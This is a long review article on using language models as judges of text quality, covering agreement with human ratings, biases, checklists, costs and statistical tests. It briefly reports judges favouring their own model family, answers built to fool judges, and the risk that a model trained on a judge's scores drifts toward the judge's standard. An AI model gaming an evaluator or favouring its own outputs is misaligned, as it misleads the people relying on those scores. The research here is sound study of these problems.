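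How well a metric correlates with human ratings depends on what the humans had to do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT did worst on RealSumm, where one of their prompts gave a correlation of 0.195, compared with 0.498 for ROUGE-1. RealSumm's human scores count how many pieces of content from a reference summary appear in the machine's version. This is close to what ROUGE measures, so the test favours ROUGE. On short stories, which can continue in many good ways, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.507, and the next best metric's was 0.324.

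### How well the experts agreed

Even the best of these correlations is far from 1, but so is the agreement between people. Gao, Ruan and colleagues correlated each SummEval expert's scores with the average of all three experts. The twelve results, one for each expert on each criterion, ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.78. They conclude that ChatGPT is still clearly behind human experts.

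This comparison is unfair to the judge, because each expert's own score is part of the average. If c is the correlation between any two experts, and their scores are equally spread out, the correlation between one expert and the average of the three is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2c}{3}}$$

Three experts whose ratings were uncorrelated (c = 0) would still get an r of 0.58. An r of 0.78 corresponds to a c of only about 0.41.

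GPT-4's scores are not part of the average. Under the same assumptions, its correlation with a single expert is its correlation with the average multiplied by r, which gives 0.536 × 0.78 ≈ 0.42. By this estimate, GPT-4 agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. For coherence alone, its correlation with an expert was somewhat lower, at about 0.49 compared with 0.56 between two experts. The formula is for Pearson correlations and is only approximate for Spearman correlations with many ties.

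GPT-4 could agree with an expert as well as another expert does and still be less accurate. Averaging the experts' scores reduces their random mistakes, but averaging GPT-4's scores would not remove a consistent error, such as overrating a certain kind of summary.

### A preference for summaries by language models

Liu and colleagues looked for one such consistent error. Annotators had already compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and the researchers had GPT-4 score the same summaries with G-Eval. They then grouped the comparisons by whether the annotators had preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or considered them equally good.

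G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, even when people had preferred the writers'. Its scores were somewhat sensitive to human preferences, since the writers' summaries scored higher when people preferred them than when people preferred GPT-3.5's. The gaps were small, with all six averages between 3.75 and 4 on the five-point scale.

One of the two explanations Liu and colleagues suggest is that good summaries are difficult to compare. Agreement between the annotators was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. Other annotators might have put many of the pairs into a different group, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong whenever it disagreed with the original ones. But difficulty alone should produce errors in both directions, and here every gap favoured GPT-3.5.

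Another explanation is that a language model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it writes and when it evaluates. This would be a form of self-preference, but GPT-4 was judging GPT-3.5's summaries, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the two models behave similarly. A third possibility is that GPT-3.5's summaries really were better on the criteria in the prompt, and that annotators who preferred the writers' versions valued something else. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues call it preliminary.

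The main concern in the G-Eval paper is the use of an LLM judge's scores as a reward in training. A model trained to maximize those scores could drift towards the judge's standard of quality and away from that of human readers.

The correlation of 0.514 doesn't measure this preference, because SummEval's summaries come from systems built before modern LLMs. *References Matter* (2025) found that traditional metrics correlated less with human ratings on LLM-written summaries than on SummEval. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 also agreed less with people on better summaries.

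### Running G-Eval with open models

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran G-Eval on SummEval with two open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to avoid depending on a commercial model such as GPT-4. They also ran UniEval. The table compares their Spearman correlations with the originally published ones.

| Criterion | G-Eval, GPT-4 (published) | G-Eval, Gemma 3 27B | G-Eval, Qwen2.5 72B | UniEval (published) | UniEval (re-run) |
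|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.582 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.575 | 0.53 |
| Consistency | 0.507 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.446 | 0.43 |
| Fluency | 0.506 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.449 | 0.34 |
| Relevance | 0.547 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.426 | 0.42 |

With Gemma, G-Eval matched human ratings about as well as with GPT-4 on coherence and relevance, and better on consistency. Qwen has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma but did worse on all four criteria. For fluency, neither model's scores correlated usefully with the human ratings.

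Herserant and Guigue print the difference from the original result next to each correlation, but for G-Eval they seem to have subtracted UniEval's published figures by mistake. For example, they list Qwen's 0.48 for relevance as an improvement of 0.06, but it is 0.07 lower than GPT-4's 0.547. For the same reason, they list the drop in the fluency correlation with Gemma as 0.45, when it should be about 0.52.

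They may also have grouped the summaries differently. Their correlations for ROUGE-1, 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.30, match those that Wang and colleagues got by pooling all 1,600 summaries. The published results for G-Eval and UniEval instead average separate correlations for each article. For ChatGPT, pooling lowered the fluency correlation from 0.380 to 0.286 with one of Wang and colleagues' prompts. A similar effect could explain most of the drop in UniEval's fluency correlation, but it is much too small to explain why G-Eval's correlation fell to zero.

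The models' ability to judge language is also an unlikely cause of the failure on fluency. SEval-Ex, a metric by the same two researchers that checks a summary statement by statement, reached 0.34 and 0.33 for fluency with the same two models, even though it is designed to measure factual accuracy. Since the two models come from different companies and both failed, the problem may lie in something they shared, such as the fluency prompt or the code that extracts the score. Herserant and Guigue list changes in the model, prompt and software versions as possible reasons for such differences in general, but they did not test which was responsible.

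Because the models were different, this tested whether G-Eval works with other models and doesn't show that the GPT-4 results were wrong. Good results on three criteria also don't guarantee good results on the fourth. A developer who switched to Gemma and checked only coherence would not have noticed that the fluency scores were useless.

In the re-run on a single graphics card, G-Eval took about 4.4 hours with Gemma and almost 18 hours with Qwen to score SummEval on all four criteria, while UniEval took five minutes. UniEval's average correlation was 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.42 for G-Eval with Gemma, because G-Eval with Gemma failed on fluency.

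With much smaller models, the correlation can disappear on every criterion. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small open models as judges, using its own set-up, and averaged each model's correlations over SummEval's four criteria. The average Spearman correlation was 0.293 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.078 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and −0.013 for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, so the smallest model's scores were no better than random numbers.

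## Do LLM judges agree with people on other tasks?

On some tasks, LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but on others they do no better than chance.

### Chatbot answers in 2023

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 human raters judged at least 20 questions each, casting about 3,000 votes in total.

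GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Two human raters agreed with each other slightly less often, at 81% and 63%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its verdicts stay close to the majority opinion. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability q. Two raters agree if they both pick it or both reject it, so

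$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.89$$

A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a single rater 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement would mean that it picked the popular answer in about 94% of cases. These figures are rough, because questions differ in how much they divide people. But they show that GPT-4's higher agreement with raters (85%, against 81% between raters) means only that its verdicts were less idiosyncratic than one person's, not that it is a better judge than a person.

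The figures without ties also leave out a lot. GPT-4 and the human rater both picked a winner in only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. This matters more for weaker judges, as the results from Chatbot Arena show. Zheng and colleagues had three models judge about 3,000 of the site's votes:

| Judge | Agreement with voters, no ties | Agreement with voters, ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% |
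| Claude v1 | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% |

The three judges do almost equally well in the first column, which leaves out ties. Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, as Claude and GPT-3.5 often did. That column therefore covers only the comparisons on which a judge was consistent.

When a rater on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But GPT-4's judgements might be persuasive whichever answer it picks, and the results fit either explanation.

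### Twenty language tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human raters. They measured agreement between the models and people with Cohen's kappa for labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and with Spearman's ρ for graded scores.

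GPT-4o had the highest averages, with a κ of 0.28 and a ρ of 0.50, but its results varied widely between datasets, some of which are shown in the table. Where several people rated each item, the last column gives the agreement between individual raters and the combined rating. This comparison favours people, as it did with SummEval's experts, because the combined rating includes each rater's own score.

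| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | Single raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instructions (LLMBar) | κ | 0.84 | – |
| Recipes, six properties | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | ρ | 0.35 | – |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat, graded properties) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
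| Safety of medical answers | κ | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched or beat single raters on recipes and factual consistency. On the safety questions in DICES, it agreed with people less often than random labels would have, which gave a negative κ. The raters didn't agree well with each other, and models refused many of the questions or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, so Bavaresco and colleagues filled in random labels. Both problems should pull κ towards zero, but not below it. The other five models in their main table also had a negative κ on DICES-990, so the models may share a standard for what is unsafe that differs from the raters'.

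The best judge varied by task. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.54 for agreement with human ratings, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o. Mixtral models also did best at judging coherence and consistency across datasets, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best at judging verbosity and whether a sentence is acceptable. None of the models did well at judging how engaging a text is. Asking for reasoning before the verdict, adding examples and rephrasing the prompt did not reliably improve agreement.

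All the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this explanation speculative, and the two groups rated different datasets, so the tasks could also explain the difference. However, studies of specialist work point the same way.

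### Dietitians, psychologists and a board of examiners

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Each expert read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers to each, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

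GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised both figures by four points. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

Each field had 25 questions, so a four-point difference may come from a single question. The margin of error on 64% would be about 19 points either way, so the gap between the judge and the experts is uncertain too. Results for particular qualities, such as clarity, rest on even fewer comparisons. In mental health, agreement on clarity fell from 70% to 40% when GPT-4 took the role of the expert, which may be a difference of three verdicts out of ten.

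In the written reasons, GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The experts often wanted a short answer that a patient could take in, and one psychologist noted that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag. For example, a psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms.

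An LLM judge made much larger errors on an exam in Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a fictional case and need at least 50 of 100 points to pass. The official committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

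| Author of the judgment | Use of the law, committee | Use of the law, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed the judgments written by GPT-4.1, Claude and Bielik, but GPT-4o passed all three easily. Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o still gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for use of the law. Its scores for style and language were much closer to the committee's, within a point for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

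The committee members said the best texts had looked like professional judgments to them too, until they read closely. GPT-4o's marks fit that first impression. Three texts and one judge model can't show how often this happens, and GPT-4o was not the strongest model available in 2025. But errors of 51 to 77 points, all in the same direction, are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Healthcare studies up to 2026

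The picture looks better in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), in which Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. They summarised the results of those that reported comparable measures of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching verdicts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's κ | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
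| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These medians come from a small part of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge failed may be less likely to publish its agreement figure. The numbers also depend on what counts as agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, the judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority in only 51%. Another study reported 80% matching verdicts and a κ of 0.59. Together, those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, probably because one label was much more common than the others.

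A judge's results can also get much worse when the material changes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Testing the judge only on the originals would not have revealed this drop.

### Answers that are right or wrong

Most of these studies treat the human verdict as the standard, even if the humans are wrong. *JudgeBench* (2024) instead uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. (It is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, the collection by Bavaresco and colleagues.) GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates, scored about 57%, while guessing would score 50%.

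That is far below GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench. In an ordinary pair of chatbot answers, the better one is often more complete or better organised, which a judge can notice without knowing much about the subject. If a wrong answer is as well written as the right one, the judge has to work out the solution to tell which is right.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score doesn't show how well current judges would do. Models that reason at length before answering should do better, since they can solve more of the problems. But the systems being judged are also improving and now make their mistakes on harder problems, so a judge that finds every error in high-school algebra may still accept a false proof.

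### Position, length and self-preference

LLM judges can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Zheng and colleagues measured three such biases in 2023.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, so the two answers were about equally good, and showed each judge every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and preferred whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude v1 was consistent in 24% of cases and preferred the first answer in 75%. This was a hard test, because even people couldn't always tell the answers apart.

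The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of calls to the judge. Putting the answers in random order avoids the extra calls and works for averages over many questions, but single verdicts remain unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three sample judgements to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. G-Eval avoids position bias because it scores one text at a time.

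Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten with each point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each rated 21 of the 23 padded answers above the originals, while GPT-4 did so for only two.

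This shows that GPT-4 could usually spot crude repetition. It doesn't rule out a preference for answers with more real detail than the reader needs, which the dietitians and psychologists noticed a year later. A common remedy is to control for length, for example by comparing answers of similar length. This can overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or a related one. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't establish a bias from these differences, since the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would need the same answer written in two models' styles, but it is hard to change the style without changing the quality.

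Hiding the names of the models is easy, but a judge may still favour a familiar style. A stronger remedy is to use a judge from another company or combine verdicts from several judges. Li and colleagues point out that a judge and a system from the same model family may have learned the same mistakes, so the judge may not recognise the system's errors even when the names are hidden.

The 2023 percentages come from models that are now several generations old. In 2026, Li and colleagues still list all three biases as risks, along with a tendency to overvalue fluent but weak reasoning, but they give no new rates. The clearest recent evidence of bias is that GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's chatbots in Han and Kim's test. Luna is an OpenAI model, so a developer who only checks whether a judge favours its maker's systems could miss this kind of bias.

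### Checklists instead of scores

G-Eval's judge gives a single number for all aspects of a summary's fluency. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces this rating with a list of yes/no questions. People first divide a criterion into parts, such as grammar and readability for fluency, and write a question for each, such as whether all words in the sentence are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then adds more specific questions and variations, and removes those that overlap or don't fit the criterion. The score is the share of questions the judge answers with "yes", so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

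Lee and colleagues compared this method with G-Eval on SummEval and Topical-Chat, using 12 judge models. They report an average gain of 0.10 in correlation with human ratings. For Spearman's ρ alone, the gains in their main table average about 0.08 on SummEval and 0.07 on Topical-Chat.

| Judge model | SummEval ρ, G-Eval | SummEval ρ, CheckEval | Topical-Chat ρ, G-Eval | Topical-Chat ρ, CheckEval |
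|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The checklist helped most where G-Eval had done badly. It made little difference with GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large, which already did well with G-Eval, and it worsened Mistral Small's results on Topical-Chat.

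The comparison also puts G-Eval at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues took only one response per prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged 20 from GPT-4. A checklist averages many small judgments even within one response, so some of its gain over G-Eval may come from the averaging alone.

The figures for older metrics need a correction too. Lee and colleagues list UniEval at 0.39 on SummEval and MoverScore at 0.47. In the G-Eval paper, 0.474 is UniEval's result and 0.385 is BARTScore's, so Lee and colleagues probably matched scores to the wrong metrics. At 0.474, UniEval does about as well as the average CheckEval judge, which reaches 0.48.

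Lee and colleagues put more weight on agreement between different judge models. Across all 12 models, Krippendorff's alpha on SummEval rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklist. This would be useful, because a score that depends less on the choice of judge is easier to reproduce. But the size of the improvement depends on how agreement is measured. When the large open models used G-Eval on Topical-Chat, their agreement was 0.01 by alpha and 0.51 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. With the checklist, both were 0.67, a gain of 0.66 by alpha but only 0.16 by kappa.

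Checklists did worse than G-Eval on some weak texts. When a dialogue reply made poor use of the fact it was supposed to include, the judge answered "no" to nearly every question, so bad and very bad replies got similar scores. On fluency, SummEval's raters had cared more about whether a summary was easy to read than about strict grammar, so a precise list of grammar questions made the judge's scores agree less with theirs.

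In *CHECK-EVAL*, Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) had GPT-4 write the whole checklist, either from the definition of a criterion or from the source text. For a passage on climate change, one question is whether the summary mentions human activity as the main driver since the 1800s. Such a question checks for particular content, which G-Eval's general instructions can't do. Pereira and colleagues report that CHECK-EVAL correlates better with human ratings on SummEval than G-Eval does.

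Lee and colleagues had people divide each criterion into parts because they found that models often did so in ways that didn't fit the criterion's definition. On pairs of Portuguese legal documents, Pereira and colleagues' checklists for relevance correlated at about 0.6 with the dataset's similarity scores, while those for fluency stayed below 0.3. Fluency is a poor guide to similarity because two equally fluent documents can have nothing else in common.

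### What good agreement depends on

How often an LLM judge agrees with people depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched, and almost always when one was much better. A high agreement rate can therefore come from an easy set of pairs. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English–German translations was 0.63 for the 2020 dataset but only 0.22 for the 2023 one, possibly because the newer systems were closer in quality.

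LLM judges usually agree with people more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In the healthcare review, a judge that checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries agreed with experts 89% of the time. A judge of counselling replies, where the criteria were more subjective, reached 73%. But precise criteria aren't enough if the judge lacks the knowledge to apply them. For the Polish exam, GPT-4o had detailed marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and still gave high marks for legal reasoning that the committee rejected.

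Stronger judges are also harder to mislead. LLMBar has an adversarial version with answers designed to fool the judge. On this version, GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and that of the smaller Mixtral 8x7B fell from 0.54 to 0.06. But general ability is only a rough guide to how well a model judges, since GPT-4o did worse than Mixtral on SummEval.

Bavaresco and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with human ratings on the specific task before using it. The sample needs to be large enough for the decision being made. If a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 randomly chosen items, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

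## Why do LLM judges scale further than human annotation, and what does the scale leave to humans?

An LLM judge can rate a reply in seconds for well under a dollar, so a developer can afford to score every reply a system gives instead of a small sample. People still have to label some replies to measure how often the judge is wrong, and using a judge reduces the number of labels needed by less than you might expect from its low price.

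### Cost, speed and repetition

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared how five LLM judges and six Rwandan doctors rated answers to medical questions from community health workers. The doctors earned about $9.17 per response. Claude 4.1 Opus, the most expensive judge, was about 75 times cheaper, at $0.118 per response in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda. Rating 100,000 responses would cost $917,000 with one doctor per response and about $12,000 with Claude.

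The judge was much cheaper than the doctors, but the exact saving is uncertain. Williams and colleagues describe 524 query-response pairs, but they also say that the doctors rated six answers to each query, or about 3,000 answers in total. If the $9.17 covered all six, a doctor's rating cost about $1.53 per answer and the saving was closer to 13-fold. But two doctors rated each answer and a third led their discussion, so a complete human rating cost more than one fee.

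Judges are also fast. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds to evaluate a clinical summary. At that speed, 10,000 summaries would take about 61 hours to evaluate one at a time, or 37 minutes with 100 running in parallel.

This matters most when the same evaluation has to run repeatedly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives model training and large public leaderboards as examples. Williams and colleagues add monitoring after release, since a model that answers a question safely now may later answer it unsafely. Expert panels are hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on expert ratings, notes that newer models cannot feasibly be added once the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts would also give somewhat different scores.

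LLM judges score more consistently than doctors. When the same model scored the Rwandan answers several times, its runs agreed with an average κ of 0.90. The average was 0.53 between two different judges, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.22 between a judge and a doctor. Because the judges agreed more with each other than with the doctors, some of their consistency may come from shared mistakes.

Finally, a developer can use the same judge on a new task by changing the prompt. All five judges in Rwanda got one prompt with the rubric and four examples of human scores, and none needed extra training. But agreement with people varies with the task and the rubric. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria in OpenAI's HealthBench, which has yes/no criteria written for each medical case. Their own judges used a general rubric, and none came close to that. Language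 also had an effect. In Kinyarwanda, the gap between MedGemma's average scores and the doctors' grew by 0.24 points on the five-point scale, while GPT-OSS's gap shrank by 0.13.

### Where the judges and the Rwandan doctors differed

The rubric had 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and potential for demographic bias, each scored from 1 to 5. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed it to bring their scores within one point of each other. Williams and colleagues dropped 18 of the 524 cases because the doctors couldn't resolve their differences.

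They called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of the doctors' average. Claude met this standard on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

A simple average of all five judges' scores was equivalent to the doctors' scores on only one criterion, so the lenient and harsh judges mostly didn't balance each other out. The best weighted average was equivalent on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit those same doctors' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

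Agreement between judges and doctors was low (κ = 0.22), so even a judge whose average matched the doctors' probably differed from them on many individual scores.

The largest failure was on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the doctors found some bias. Without the doctors' scores, the judges' results would have looked like evidence that the answers were unbiased. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't help, because the average of five perfect scores is still perfect. Williams and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't recognise demographic bias in text they read. This goes further than their evidence, because they tried only one simple prompt, and they acknowledge that one with more local context or worked examples might do better.

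The doctors were biased too. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers by fellow clinicians as for other answers. Gemini favoured answers from its own model family by a factor of 1.66. It also strongly preferred longer answers, despite instructions not to, while the doctors preferred them only slightly. Williams and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may disagree with doctors because its rating is closer to the truth.

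*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a judge closely reproduced physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions about medical procedures, but it still recommends using the judge to screen large numbers of answers and sending uncertain or safety-sensitive ones to a physician.

### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure such as a κ of 0.6 doesn't tell a researcher whether a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and works as follows:

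1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches those of the remaining annotators. For categories, this is the share of them who chose the same label. For ratings, it depends on the distance between the scores.
3. Do the same for the annotator who was set aside.
4. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as this annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
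5. Test whether the judge's percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
7. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.

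Suppose an expert and a judge label 100 items. The judge is closer to the other experts on 18, the expert is closer on 22, and they tie on 60. The judge does at least as well on 78% of the items and the expert on 82%. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.2}{0.63/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.5$$

Here d̄ is the expert's lead of 0.04, and s is the standard deviation of the per-item differences. The p-value is about 0.007, so the judge wins, even though the expert did slightly better. With an ε of 0.1, t would be about −0.95 and the judge would not win. The result depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up for a lower price.

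Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. With four labelled examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. This result is compatible with GPT-4's high agreement with raters on MT-Bench, because a failed test doesn't prove that the judge is worse than people. If the annotators disagree a lot with each other, it is hard to show that a judge is as good as any of them.

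A single result for a whole dataset can also hide large differences. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital would need to run the test separately for each feature.

A judge can also do well on the test by guessing the usual score. On SummEval, Mistral 7B's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.12 with the experts', compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert 62% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels and offer a modified test for such data. The same problem could arise with rare failures, because a judge that passes everything would nearly always match the annotators.

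*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly replaces one of several human labels with the judge's and checks whether agreement among the labels gets worse. About 100 items are often enough for the test. On real data, LLMs passed it in about half of the set-ups.

### How many labels a judge can save

A researcher can also use the judge to supplement human labels, for example through prediction-powered inference. The researcher averages the judge's scores over many outputs, then corrects this average using a smaller sample that people have also labelled. If the judge passes 76% of all outputs, and people pass four percentage points more than the judge in the labelled sample, the estimate is 80%. The method is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated samples.

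Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings from any such method. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- People and the judge give each output a score of 0 or 1, and the human score counts as the truth.
- People label a random sample of outputs. The judge can score any number of them.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.

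Let r be the Pearson correlation between the human and the judge's scores, and let τ be the factor by which the judge increases the effective number of human labels. Then

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

Let b be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that truly pass, and A the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with people. If 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then r² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited.

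For example, suppose people rate 80 of every 100 outputs as good. The judge passes 68 of the good ones and 8 of the 20 bad ones, so it agrees with people on 80 of the 100. The correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is about 0.42, which gives a τ of at most 1.22. With 1,000 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,220 human labels alone. The gain is small despite 80% agreement because a judge that passed every output would agree with people just as often.

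The condition A ≤ b holds when a judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. This is likely when a developer evaluates a new model that is stronger than any available judge, or when failures are rare. If 99% of a chatbot's replies are safe, a judge must agree with people more than 99% of the time for the limit not to apply.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the maximum savings on real data. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, τ stayed below 2 for every model. With yes/no scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes/no verdict helped somewhat, but they proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference in that case.

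Larger savings are possible if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem does not rule out using a judge for rough screening, which may not need an unbiased estimate.

### Correcting a judged failure rate

If people have measured how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the rate of failures it reports. Let f be the share of outputs the judge flags and π the true failure rate. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of failures it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. The flagged outputs are a mixture of detected failures and false alarms:

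$$f = \pi \times Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity.

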